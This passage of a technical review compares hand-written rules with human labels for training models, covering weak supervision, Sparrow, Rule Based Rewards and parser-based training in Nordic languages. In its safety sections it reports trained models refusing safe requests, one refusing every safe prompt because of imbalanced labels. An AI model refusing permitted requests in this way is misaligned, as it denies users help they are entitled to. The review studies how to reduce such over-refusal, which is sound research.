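In an older experiment, reported in *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007) did use penalties, and they counted labels more carefully. They trained a hidden Markov model to split a bibliographic citation into fields such as author, title and date. This simple statistical model assigns a field to each word based on the word itself and the previous word's field. They wrote eleven rules, including that each field appears at most once and that a new field can start only after a punctuation mark.

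For a citation $x$ and a proposed labelling $y$, the program maximised

$$\log p(x,y) - \sum_i \rho_i\, d_i(x,y),$$

where $d_i$ measures how badly the labelling breaks rule $i$ and $\rho_i$ is the penalty. They set every $\rho_i$ for citations to $-\log 10^{-4}$, or about 9.2, so one violation counted against a labelling as much as a ten-thousandfold drop in its probability.

The program first trained a model on a handful of citations that people had labelled. It then used that model and the penalties to find the 50 best labellings of each of 1,000 unlabelled citations. It trained a new model on those labellings, averaged it with the original model, giving the original a 10% weight, and repeated the cycle five times. The rules could also be applied when the finished model labelled new citations. Chang and colleagues tested the rules separately in training and in labelling new citations.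 The table gives the percentage of words labelled correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Labelled citations | Labels only | Labels and unlabelled text | Same, with rules in training | Labels only, with rules at test time | Rules in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.1 | 63.6 | 71.0 | 66.6 | 77.8 |
| 10 | 64.6 | 69.8 | 76.7 | 78.1 | 83.8 |
| 20 | 70.1 | 75.0 | 79.4 | 81.1 | 86.1 |
| 25 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
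| 300 | 86.1 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 92.5 | 93.5 |

With 20 labelled citations and the rules, the program did as well as it did with 300 labelled citations and no rules. Only part of this reduction in labels applies to rule penalties in the training of a language model. Such a model is normally used without the checker, so the relevant column is the one with rules in training only. In that column, 20 labels gave 79.4% and 25 gave 82.0%, well short of the 86.1% from 300. The difference between that column and the one to its left shows what the rules added to training, which was 7.4 points with 5 labels, 4.4 with 20 and 1.1 with 300.

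Applying the rules at test time still added 6.4 points with 300 labels. A hidden Markov model uses only neighbouring fields, so it cannot represent a rule that a field may appear only once, however many labels it is trained on. A rule remains useful when the model cannot learn the same thing from labels. Modern language models can represent far more, so they have fewer such gaps, but a developer could still run the checker after training and reject replies that break a rule.

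Chang and colleagues also compared penalties with outright bans in their second task, extracting fields such as rent and size from apartment advertisements. The rule about punctuation usually holds in these advertisements but has exceptions. With 100 labelled advertisements, accuracy was 76.3% without the rules, 78.7% when the program treated violations as impossible, and 80.6% with a mild penalty. A ban forces the program to make a mistake on every exception, but with a mild penalty it can break the rule when the text gives strong evidence for doing so.

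Both tasks suit rules unusually well. Each citation has one correct labelling, and the rules hold for the great majority of citations, whereas the length rule on HH-RLHF is right barely more than half the time. Chang and colleagues also tuned the penalty size on a separate development set, whose labels are not included in the counts of 5 to 300.

### The labels that nobody counts

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Weaker Than You Think* that uncounted labels like these explain most of the reported success of weak supervision. Researchers who train on weak labels usually keep a validation set of clean human labels to choose settings such as when to stop training. They could train directly on those clean labels, so Zhu and colleagues tried that on eight English datasets, covering tasks such as sorting news by topic and finding names in text.

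Without clean labels, all five weak-supervision methods tested did about as well as the weak labels themselves, or worse. Choosing settings with a weakly labelled validation set worked no better than choosing them at random. With clean validation labels, the methods improved on the weak labels, and about 30 labels per class gave most of the benefit.

Training directly on the same clean labels usually worked better still, but COSINE, one of the best methods for learning from weak labels, did better when there were fewer than five labels per class. On most of the text-classification tasks, direct training caught up at about ten labels per class. On the hardest dataset, which involves identifying 18 kinds of name and number, it needed 400 labelled sentences to catch up, only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences that COSINE used.

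A fairer way to use rules is to train on the weak labels first and the clean ones afterwards. Zhu and colleagues also tested this, and it made the simplest weak-supervision method as good as the sophisticated ones. But with 50 clean labels per class (or 500 clean sentences for tasks that identify names), training on both beat training on the clean labels alone by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

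They also found that the clean labels were most useful where they contradicted the rules. Results got much worse when more than 70% of the clean labels agreed with the weak ones, and were best when about half did. A clean label that agrees with a rule only reinforces what the model has already learned from that rule, including its bias. A developer with money for a few hundred labels might therefore do best to buy many of them for pairs the rules probably get wrong, such as pairs on which two rules disagree.

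Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) made the main reply in *Stronger Than You Think*. They accepted the result but attributed it to the datasets, most of which have few classes, need no expert knowledge and come with carelessly written rules. They measured the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on those labels alone does as well as using the rules too. They confirmed that it was usually low on the old datasets, at under 200 labels for four of the six they tested. It was above 1,000 on two new datasets, one of customers' questions to a bank in 77 categories and one of product reviews in 31. On a dataset of unfair terms in online contracts, labels alone still did worse when all 200 available labels were used, with an F1 score of 0.35 against 0.58 with the rules.

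Part of this disagreement arises because Zhu and colleagues count labels per class, while Zhang and colleagues count them in total. A thousand labels across 77 categories is about 13 per category, close to the ten that Zhu and colleagues found sufficient. The results still differ on ChemProt, a ten-class task in which the model identifies how a chemical acts on a protein. Zhang and colleagues put the crossover there at about 800 labels, or 80 per class. Their comparison sets a higher bar for training on clean labels alone, because the rival model trains on weak labels first and then on the same clean labels.

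ChemProt also shows the effect of better rules. Zhang and colleagues revised the keywords with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, and made some rules depend on how far apart the chemical and the protein are in the text. Coverage fell from 86% to 81%, but accuracy rose from 55% to 63%, and the crossover point (measured by F1) doubled to about 1,600 labels. The table gives test accuracy with the revised rules. The last column gives the number of extra labels a model without the rules would have needed for the same score, estimated by linear interpolation between the measured points.

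| Human labels | Labels only | Rules, then labels | Labels the rules were worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.4% | 62.5% | about 180 |
| 200 | 58.5% | 68.5% | about 200 |
| 401 | 68.4% | 72.6% | about 190 |
| 803 | 77.3% | 77.8% | about 90 |
| 1,607 | 81.6% | 82.0% | beyond the data |

The advantage falls from 12 points to less than one, but the rules are worth roughly 200 labels at each of the first three sizes. The simple theory predicts that the number of labels a biased rule is worth stays constant in this way. At 803 labels the estimate drops to 90, but it is unreliable because the two scores are within each other's margin of error. The same calculation for MASSIVE18, a task of sorting requests to a voice assistant into 18 types, gives between 110 and 180 labels. The contract dataset does not fit the prediction. Its rules were worth about 30 labels when the model had 12 or 25, and about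 150 when it had 50, perhaps because more than 90% of the sentences belong to one class and a handful of random labels contains hardly any unfair terms.

The crossover points leave out some of what it takes to write rules. Zhang and colleagues looked at 250 labelled reviews while writing the rules for the product dataset, and the model trained on labels alone was not given those reviews. Zhu and colleagues add that people who know the subject and can also express that knowledge in code are harder to find and more expensive than annotators. Rules can be reused, however. Zhang and colleagues translated Chinese and Japanese requests into English, applied the English rules, and reached crossover points above 1,000 labels in both languages without writing new rules.

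It is unclear which of these tasks preference data most resembles. Preference labels have two classes, like the sentiment datasets on which labels alone caught up quickly. But DeBERTa was barely above chance on HH-RLHF after training on 2,895 labels, so preferences are much harder to learn than sentiment, which should leave more room for rules to help. However, the rules for preferences are also much worse than ChemProt's. Their accuracies are in the fifties with only two classes, while ChemProt's rules were right 55% to 63% of the time with ten.

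The objection does apply to the experiment by Hauptvogel and colleagues. They compared their method with training directly on the same human labels, as Zhu and colleagues ask, but they measured the accuracy of their rules on more than 16,000 other labelled pairs, a separate tenth of HH-RLHF. That is over eleven times the 1,448 labels in the smallest experiment, and more than the 14,472 at which the rules had stopped helping. They could have used fewer pairs, but showing that the length rule, with 52.36% accuracy, beats chance by two standard errors takes about 1,800 pairs that the rule covers, which is still more than the smallest training set contained. A developer with only 1,448 labels would have to use the rules without testing them or take rules from someone with more data.

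### Experiments since 2025

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to hold a set of rule penalties fixed, vary the number of human preference labels, and then train a language model by reinforcement learning. The closest one trains robots. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a hand-written reward to one learned from preferences:

$$r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r_0).$$

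Here $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $a$ is its action, $r_0$ is the written part of the reward and $r'$ is a learned correction. For a robot arm, $r_0$ was minus the distance from the hand to the object and from the object to its goal. In tasks where the robot had only camera images, $r_0$ was a rule-based penalty that subtracted 1 whenever the hand left a permitted region.

Cao and colleagues fit the learned part of the reward, $r'$, with the written reward $r_0$ already in the sum, so $r'$ learns from the preferences only what $r_0$ leaves out or gets wrong. With an ordinary rule penalty, the reward model learns from preferences first and the developer subtracts the penalty afterwards, so no preference label can correct a bad rule. In one test, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of $r_0$, so that it rewarded the robot for moving away from its target. The combined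 system still reached a 100% success rate, because $r'$ learned that low values of $r_0$ went with preferred behaviour.

Cao and colleagues cut the full schedule of 5,000 preferences over 500,000 training steps in several ways. When they collected five preferences at a time instead of 50 (500 in total), or 50 at a quarter of the usual frequency (1,250 in total), the success rate of PEBBLE, an established method that learns from preferences alone, fell below 60%. When they combined the preferences with a reward written by either a person or GPT-5, the success rate stayed at 85% or higher. With the written reward and no preferences, the robot succeeded at most 60% of the time on the two tasks they tested.

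These are strong results for combining rules with few labels, but a language model's rules are rarely this informative. The distance to the target guides a robot at every step, while a rule against flattery doesn't show a model how to answer the question. The preferences were also cleaner than human ones because they came from a program that knew the true reward. In a smaller trial, five volunteers gave 400 preferences on a window-opening task, and the version with a written reward again learned faster. However, the volunteers could see each clip's total reward, which probably made their choices more consistent.

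*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of preference pairs in a language-model experiment, but it uses rules to replace the human labels instead of adding to them. The experiment used 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. For each pair, a small model picked the five most relevant of 100 safety rules, a larger one (Llama3-70B) scored both responses against those rules, and the response with the higher average score became the winner. One reward model was trained on these labels and another on the original human labels, both starting from a reward model that already scored 92.7 on a safety benchmark. The last two columns give scores on the part of the benchmark in which a harmless request contains an alarming word and the model should prefer an answer to a refusal. The starting model scored 96.4 on that part.

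| Pairs | Safety score, human labels | Safety score, rule labels | Harmless requests, human labels | Harmless requests, rule labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 95.8 | 91.6 |
| 2,000 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 90.4 |
| 5,000 | 91.2 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 89.6 |

The rule labels gave a higher overall score than the human labels at every size, but the number of pairs made almost no difference. The human labels never improved on the starting model, and 5,000 of them made it worse. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how many human labels a rule label is worth. The starting model had presumably learned most of what HH-RLHF could teach it about safety, so labels were not really scarce. The rule labels also taught the reward model to prefer refusals too often, and its score on harmless requests fell by nearly 7 points after 5,000 pairs. With only two random seeds per size, differences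 of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful, but the gap on harmless requests is much larger than the variation between seeds.

Other recent methods extract the rules from preference labels, so a shortage of labels can limit the rules too. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes criteria to explain why people preferred one answer, keeps those that correctly identify the preferred answer, and stops when new pairs no longer yield new criteria. On one dataset it stopped after 70 pairs, or 1.5% of those available. The paper takes this as evidence that a small number of criteria govern human preferences. However, stopping shows only that the language model has no new criteria to propose, and it could have missed some that matter to people.

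*AutoRule* (2025) describes a similar method that extracts rules from 256 preference examples and does go on to reinforcement learning, with the rules as an extra reward. But it adds that reward to the score of a reward model trained on a filtered version of UltraFeedback, which has nearly 64,000 labelled pairs. A developer with only 256 labels could extract the rules but could not reproduce the rest of the system.

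## Safety training: rules and human labels compared

Safety training allows a direct comparison between rules and human labels, because a company's safety policy already consists largely of rules. Annotators need written instructions about which requests a model should refuse and what a good refusal contains, and a developer can give much the same instructions to a checker. When DeepMind trained Sparrow in 2022, it had people check whether responses followed its rules. In a method OpenAI published in 2024, a language model did most of the checking.

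### Sparrow: rules that people checked

Glaese and colleagues asked participants to talk to Sparrow, try to trick it into breaking a particular rule, and then judge whether it had. They collected more than 14,000 of these conversations, or about 630 for each of the 23 rules. They used the judgements to train a model that read a rule and a conversation and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken the rule. Sparrow's reward combined this estimate with the score of an ordinary reward model trained on about 73,000 preference comparisons.

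Asking raters about one rule at a time shows the second model why a reply was bad. If a rater only marks a reply as harmful, the model needs many examples to learn whether the problem was an insult, medical advice or something else. Glaese and colleagues found that models given the text of the rule used the ratings more efficiently.

Participants could still trick Sparrow into breaking the rules 8% of the time after training. DeepMind (2022) reports that its original dialogue model broke them roughly three times as often. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the original model had no preference training either. Sparrow could also still show problems that the rules did not mention, such as biases that appear only across many conversations. A checker that reads one conversation at a time would have difficulty detecting these biases.

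### How Rule Based Rewards work

Mu and colleagues replaced most of the human judgement with a language model. Their method, Rule Based Rewards, starts from a policy on four kinds of content: erotic material, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The policy assigns one of three responses to each request. A request for malware gets a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A request for suicide methods gets a soft refusal, which is sympathetic and encourages the user to seek help. The model should answer everything else, including safe requests on sensitive subjects, such as classifying a hateful message.

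The researchers broke this policy into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticises the user's request". They had noticed that language models judge such narrow statements more accurately than they rate a reply against a whole policy. Rules then sort replies into five classes, from ideal to disallowed, according to which propositions are true. The rules depend on the request, so a hard refusal must contain an apology but an answer to a safe request need not.

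A language model, the grader, considers each proposition separately. The training program uses the probability the grader assigns to "yes", not the answer itself. It also multiplies the relevant probabilities together to estimate how likely the reply is to belong to each class. This gives between 18 and 23 numbers for each reply, called features and written $\phi_i$. The total reward for reply $c$ to prompt $p$ is

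$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{model}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

The weights can be positive or negative, so the method is broader than a rule penalty. It can reward a reply for a sympathetic apology and penalize one for lecturing.

To choose the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, they might generate one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with the disallowed content. The rules determine the correct order, so nobody has to compare the replies by hand. For every pair in which reply $a$ should rank above reply $b$, the program then minimises

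$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,a)\big),$$

which is known as a hinge loss. It reaches zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. Suppose a reward model trained only on helpfulness gives working malware 2.0 and a short refusal 0.5 (invented numbers). The loss starts at 2.5, and the rules have to favour the refusal by 2.5 points to bring it to zero.

Reward-model scores have no natural unit, but the program largely solves this problem by fitting the weights to the scores of the particular reward model in use. A lead of more than one point also doesn't reduce the hinge loss any further. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the aim is to enforce the safety rules without affecting the final reward more than necessary, so that the reward model can still guide things like writing style. There are so few weights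 that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each kind of response were enough.

The human input was mainly a set of 518 completions that the researchers labelled by hand. They marked whether each proposition was true of each completion, and reworded the grader's questions until its answers agreed with their labels.

### Results on the large model

For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained a model on safety labels from human annotators, who had already spent several months labelling similar prompts under similar instructions. The annotators rated four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7, giving about 23,500 ratings for the 5,871 training prompts. The researchers trained a third model on helpfulness data alone. The models in the table were about the size of GPT-4, though OpenAI trained them on a much reduced mix of data.

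| | Helpfulness data only | Human safety labels | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disallowed content, human evaluation | 93.6% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Safe requests answered, human evaluation | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| F1 of the two rows above | 95.8 | 91.7 | 97.1 |
| No disallowed content, WildChat | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests answered, XSTest | 99.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the safety score and the share of safe requests that the model answered. The model trained with rules has a clearly higher F1 than the one trained on human labels. Its lead over the model with no safety training is only 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

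The model without safety training probably scored 95.8 on safety mainly because of the choice of prompts. The human evaluators judged that the model should answer 283 of them and refuse 70, and the safety score apparently counts replies to both kinds. A model can hardly fail on safety when the request is harmless. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, gives a harder test because the researchers kept only 790 prompts that an automatic filter had marked as unsafe. The model trained only on helpfulness produced disallowed content in almost a third of its replies to these prompts.

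The model trained on human labels was safer on WildChat, where 99.82% of its responses avoided disallowed content, against 96.03% for the rule-trained model. By these figures, the rule-trained model gave disallowed content about 22 times as often, even though they come from the grader used in training, which might have been expected to favour the rules. Two independent filters also showed the model trained on human labels to be safer, but with a ratio of about four.

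F1 weights safety and answering safe requests equally, but a developer may not. The model trained on human labels would give about 38 fewer disallowed answers than the rule-trained model per 1,000 unsafe requests like those in WildChat, but it would refuse about 123 more per 1,000 safe requests like those in the human evaluation. A company might accept that trade if it were worried about instructions for weapons, but probably not if it were worried about swearing. The evaluation prompts were close to the boundary of the policy, so neither model would refuse everyday requests this often.

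The automatic labels used to train the models with rules may be one cause of the rules' weaker safety, separate from how well the rules describe a good refusal. These labels marked whether each prompt called for a refusal, which determined the rules the program applied. People disagreed with 15% of the labels that marked a prompt as safe to answer. As a result, the rule reward encouraged the model to answer roughly 430 training prompts that people had placed in one of the refusal categories.

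### Cutting the human labels to 518

Mu and colleagues also trained smaller models with about 0.5% of the computing power used for the large ones. For these, they reduced the human data to 518 completions, the same number they had labelled to tune the grader. In the paper's results table for these models, the safety and over-refusal headings appear to be swapped. As printed, the model trained on human labels rarely refuses safe requests but often gives disallowed content, the reverse of the large-model results and of the paper's own text. The table below swaps the headings back, which doesn't affect F1.

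| Training data for safety | No disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Ideal refusal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 89.9 |
| 518 human-labelled completions | 94.9% | 71.5% | 1.2% | 81.5 |
| All human labels | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% | 85.7 |
| Rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Rules and all human labels | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% | 93.9 |

With 518 completions each, training with the rules gave an F1 score of 94.1, and training with human labels gave 81.5. The shortage of labels explains only about a third of that difference. Using the full set of human-labelled completions, about 45 times as many, raised F1 by 4.2 points, which was still 8.4 points below the rules and also below the model trained with no safety data.

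Under the simple theory, labels are noisy but unbiased, and only rules make the same mistake repeatedly. In this experiment, however, the human labels seem to have been biased towards refusal, and collecting more of them did not remove the bias. The paper gives another example of bias, in which some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. More labels from the same annotators would have strengthened that preference.

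The style column fits the theory better. It shows how often the model's refusals were in the ideal form, with no lecture or unnecessary detail. Human labels could teach this style, but it took a lot of them. The rate rose from 1.2% with 518 human-labelled completions to 93.8% with the full set, well above the 76.7% from the rules.

The last row shows the effect of adding human labels (about 23,500 ratings) to the rules. F1 did not improve, although safety and style were slightly better and over-refusal slightly worse.

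However, the test with 518 completions is not a fair comparison. Mu and colleagues point out that different people labelled the two sets. The researchers' labels also contained more information. Annotators gave each completion one rating, while the researchers judged each proposition separately, making about 7,600 yes-or-no judgements even if they marked only the propositions relevant to each kind of response. The rule-trained model also learned from thousands of synthetic examples of ideal replies, which the model with 518 human-labelled completions did not have.

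All the scores for the smaller models come from the grader, so the rule-trained model was tested on roughly what it had been rewarded for. This probably does not explain the rules' advantage over human labels, because on the large models the rules led by 3.3 points in the grader's scores and by 5.4 points in human evaluators' scores. The evaluators did not see the models' names, but they were on the research team and might have recognised a model's usual wording.

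### How human labels led a model to refuse everything

These tables use a corrected version of the human labels. Mu and colleagues' first model trained on human data refused every safe prompt in the evaluation, which also gave it a perfect safety score. The cause was an imbalance in data that made up only 1% of the reward model's training set.

Annotators rated four replies to every prompt. They rated a refusal highest for the 2,679 prompts that called for a hard refusal. A reward model also needs examples of refusals rated below other replies when the request is safe, but only about a third of the safe prompts had a bad refusal among their four replies. The instructions asked for varied replies without specifying how many should be refusals. As a result, the reward model's training data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones.

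The simplest pattern in such data is that refusals are good. The other 99% of the training set probably did little to correct this, because it came from ordinary helpful conversations with no unsafe requests and presumably few refusals. The researchers found that the reward model scored refusals of safe prompts almost as highly as helpful answers. During reinforcement learning, the policy could then refuse everything while losing little reward.

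To fix the data, they replaced one of the weaker replies to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The retrained large model refused about 15% of safe prompts instead of all of them. Such a large effect from a simple change suggests that more balancing might have improved the human baseline further. The gap between rules and human labels may therefore partly reflect how much work went into each.

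A direct rule penalty avoids this failure because it does not depend on which examples someone happened to collect. Whenever the policy refuses a safe prompt during training, the grader detects the refusal and immediately lowers the reward. The policy's own outputs supply the bad refusals that were missing from the human data.

Mu and colleagues conclude that turning instructions into training data for a reward model can lose information. They did not test this separately, which would have required training a reward model on their rule-generated comparisons and testing it against the direct reward. Li and colleagues' experiment on automatically selected safety rules gives some support to this conclusion, since a reward model trained on their rule-generated labels also favoured refusals too often.

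Training with rules also depends on a balanced mix of prompts. When Mu and colleagues trained on a higher proportion of prompts requiring refusal, the model became safer but refused more safe requests. Soft refusals were poor at first because too few training prompts called for them. Increasing those prompts from about a quarter as many as the safe prompts to roughly as many improved the style without harming the other safety scores. A developer can make that change by sampling the existing prompts differently, while fixing the imbalance in the human data required new replies and a new reward model.

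### The grader, the weights and the reward model

The four graders' average accuracies ranged from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest, but there were serious failures on individual propositions. The second-largest grader averaged 74.84% but judged correctly only 29% of the time whether a reply contained a refusal, compared with 98% for the largest. The largest grader's lowest score was 83%, on whether a reply answered the request completely and accurately. Some of these figures may be too high, because the researchers measured accuracy on the completions they had used to tune the questions.

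The smallest grader produced a fairly good reward for hard refusals even though its accuracy was below 50%. The fitted weights help explain this. Suppose a grader gives a 90% probability of "threatening" to a threat and 70% to a polite reply. It would answer "yes" both times, but the fitting can still use the difference between the two probabilities. It can also reverse the sign of a feature whose probabilities tend to be higher for the wrong replies.

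The table shows how often the combined reward ranked a worse reply above the ideal one.

| Grader | Hard refusals | Soft refusals | Safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Second smallest | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Second largest | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Largest | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

A weak grader made most of its mistakes on safe requests. The models trained with these graders showed the same pattern, with safety about constant across grader sizes and over-refusal falling as the grader grew. A developer who tests only for harmful replies would miss the over-refusal and could easily conclude that a small grader is good enough.

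Mu and colleagues then changed other parts of the method, again with the smaller policy model. The headings in this table are also corrected.

| Change | No disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Ideal refusal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| Hand-set weights, ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |
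| No reward model on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% | 92.7 |
| No synthetic examples of ideal replies | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% | 92.2 |
| Synthetic examples, but no rule reward | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 92.3 |

The hand-set weights gave 1 point to an ideal reply, a third of a point to one with minor style faults, and −1 to one with disallowed content. They worked nearly as well as fitted weights on F1 but almost completely failed to teach the ideal style. The two-thirds-point gap between an ideal refusal and a wordy one was presumably too small to outweigh the reward model's preferences.

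The results with the larger weights are more useful for choosing between rules and human labels. Safety rose to 98.6%, close to the 99.3% from human labels, while the model refused half as many safe requests (12.3% against 24.7%). The human labels' advantage in safety on WildChat may therefore come more from how strongly Mu and colleagues weighted the rules than from the limits of rules themselves. They did not report a WildChat test with the larger weights, so this is a guess.

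Removing the reward model from safety prompts lowered F1 by 1.4 points, barely more than the margin of error. This does not show that the rules can work without preference labels, because the reward model still scored all the other prompts. F1 also measures only whether the model answered or refused, so it would not have shown whether answers became less useful or harder to read.

The last row shows why the rules had to be part of the reward. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of ideal replies brought the share of ideal refusals to 56.2%. Reinforcement learning against the helpfulness reward model then reduced it to zero, because that model did not reward keeping the ideal style.

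Rules also helped when existing labels were out of date. A reward model trained on old safety data produced a policy with an F1 of 87.7, and adding the rules raised this to 94.2, mostly by reducing over-refusal. This may be the most practical use of the method for a company that has just changed its safety guidelines, because it can keep the old labels and change only the rules.

### What the count of 518 leaves out

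Mu and colleagues describe their method as needing little human data. This is true of the safety rules themselves, but the method also depends on several models built with a great deal of human data.

The largest of these dependencies is the reward model for helpfulness, which every rule-trained model in the experiments used. When the human safety labels were combined with the helpfulness comparisons, they made up only about 1% of the reward model's data.

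The grader was a large model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on examples of helpful conversation. In the experiments on the smaller policy, the grader had taken about 200 times as much computing power to train as the policy, and models of the grader's size also generated the synthetic replies. The smaller policy was thus learning partly from a much more capable model. In the main experiments the grader and the policy were the same size, so the score of 97.1 doesn't reflect help from a more capable model.

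The method also needs a moderation model to find unsafe prompts and sort them by category. OpenAI trained one for the purpose, but a developer without one may need additional labels, according to the paper. For evaluation, the researchers also assigned policy categories by hand to 1,338 test prompts, more than twice the number of completions they labelled to tune the grader.

Most of this work is shared with other training or done only once. A large company needs a reward model for helpfulness anyway, and can use the same grader for its next policy, so adding a safety rule may require only a few hundred more labelled completions. For a small team, the amount of work depends largely on whether it can get a suitable grader and reward model from someone else.

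### Later versions of the idea

It is unclear whether anyone outside OpenAI has replicated the comparison with human labels. Later researchers have mostly changed the checker or applied rules to new kinds of behaviour.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) tries to make a grader's decisions easier to check. It notes that Rule Based Rewards and two newer approaches, safe-completion training and deliberative alignment, all rely on a prompted language model to decide whether a reply satisfies a rule. In the paper's system, SPL, a language model still identifies the attributes of a reply, but the program stores them and applies fixed rules to produce a preference label. Anyone can then recompute the label and see which attribute decided it, which makes mistakes easier to trace, although a wrong attribute still gives a wrong label.

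The same paper cites evidence that consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. Two judge models in commercial use gave highly repeatable verdicts (test-retest reliability above 0.95) but were severely biased towards answers in a particular position. Rule Based Rewards should avoid this bias because the grader considers one reply at a time, but the grader can still be consistently wrong about a single reply.

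*RUBAS* (2026) includes a rule-based reward for agents that use software tools, as one of the methods against which it tests its own. The reward starts from a score for completion, $R_c$, and multiplies it by values that are each 1 or 0:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_c \cdot \text{INV} & \text{if the request is harmless,} \\ R_c \cdot \text{ST} \cdot \text{INV} & \text{if it is sensitive,} \\ R_c \cdot \text{REF} \cdot (1 - \text{INV}) & \text{if it is harmful.} \end{cases}$$

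INV is 1 if the agent used any tool, ST is 1 if it used only tools from a safe list, and REF is 1 if it refused. Because the terms are multiplied, breaking a rule removes the whole reward. Code can check INV and ST exactly, which avoids much of the uncertainty of a language-model grader. But someone must still sort the requests into harmless, sensitive and harmful beforehand, and if they mislabel a harmful request, the formula rewards the agent for carrying it out.

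## Low-resource languages: training on a parser's verdicts

OpenAI used its safety rules alongside a reward model trained on a large amount of preference data. Most small languages have no such reward model, but many have a parser. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues used parsers to train language models in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian Bokmål (the more common written form of Norwegian) without human preference labels.

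### How a parser produces training pairs

Their main model, GPT-SW3-1.3B, is a small model pretrained on Nordic languages, though Icelandic made up only 2.7% of the text. For Icelandic, the researchers took 20,000 sentences, gave the model the first four to six tokens of each, and had it write 16 continuations. Greynir, an Icelandic parser, then analysed every continuation. A continuation $g$ in which Greynir could not parse a single sentence scored −1. Any other continuation scored

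$$R(g) = 0.8\,\big(0.5 + 0.5\,c(g)\,\bar{s}(g)\big) + 0.2\,m(g).$$

Here $c$ is the share of sentences that parse. Greynir also gives each parse a quality score $s$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average of $\sigma(s/50)$, which converts those scores to values between 0 and 1. The last term, $m$, measures word variety. It is the share of distinct words in a 20-token window, averaged as the window moves through the text.

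One Icelandic prompt means "We wandered back downtown where". The untrained model continued with "we were getting coffee and chatted", but used a singular form of "chatted" with a plural subject. The trained model continued with "we managed to get coffee before we left", with every verb in the right form. Suppose these were candidates for a training pair, and Greynir rejected the first and gave the second a quality score of 40 (an invented number). Then $\bar{s} = \sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. With $c = 1$ and a word variety of 0.95, the second continuation scores $0.8 \times 0.845 + 0.19 = 0.87$, which is 1.87 more than the first.

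For each prompt, the highest-scoring continuation becomes the preferred one. The rejected one is the lower-scoring candidate closest to two standard deviations below the group's mean, which is meant to avoid unusually bad text. Because a failed parse scores far lower than anything else, the rejected continuation will usually be one that failed to parse, if the group contains any. DPO then trains the model on the pairs.

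The researchers discard pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.15. For example, a third continuation that also parses, with the same word variety but a quality score of only 10, would score 0.81, too close to 0.87 to form a pair. Any continuation with a valid sentence scores above 0.4, which is more than 1.4 above a failed one, so the threshold can remove only pairs in which both continuations parsed. It doesn't remove pairs in which Greynir wrongly rejected one continuation. In one test, Greynir rejected 11.7% of 300 correct Icelandic sentences. The rejected sentences were verbless fragments from parliamentary text, so training may teach the model to avoid such fragments.

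### Results in three languages

The table gives the share of continuations with at least one valid sentence, before and after training, according to both the parser used for training and Stanza, a parser trained on other data. The last row leaves out ties.

| | Icelandic | Danish | Norwegian Bokmål |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training parser | 70.4% → 88.7% | 69.0% → 96.9% | 66.5% → 94.5% |
| Independent parser | 75.8% → 80.3% | 86.0% → 99.0% | 89.0% → 97.5% |
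| Native speakers preferring the trained model | 80% | 69% | 52% |

Danish training ran for up to four rounds, with new continuations each time, and the other two languages had one round.

The Icelandic gain on the independent parser is the least certain of the parser results. It amounts to 18 of 400 continuations, or about one and a half standard errors, and the average gain over three training runs was 3.3 points. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues also used this parser to choose the threshold and the number of rounds, so some of the gain may come from selecting settings that scored well by chance. Stanza's Icelandic version was trained on prose from the 10th to 18th centuries, so it is poorly suited to assessing modern sentences. A third check, the share of words found in a database of Icelandic word forms, rose by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

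The native speakers provide better evidence that the Icelandic text improved. Three of them compared 43 pairs, and of their 129 judgements, 83 favoured the trained model, 21 the base model and 25 neither. The trained models wrote about 28% more words in both Icelandic and Danish, so the speakers may simply have preferred longer text. But when the trained model's continuation was no longer than the base model's, it still won 77% of Icelandic judgements and 76% of Danish ones, though those figures come from only 19 and 14 pairs.

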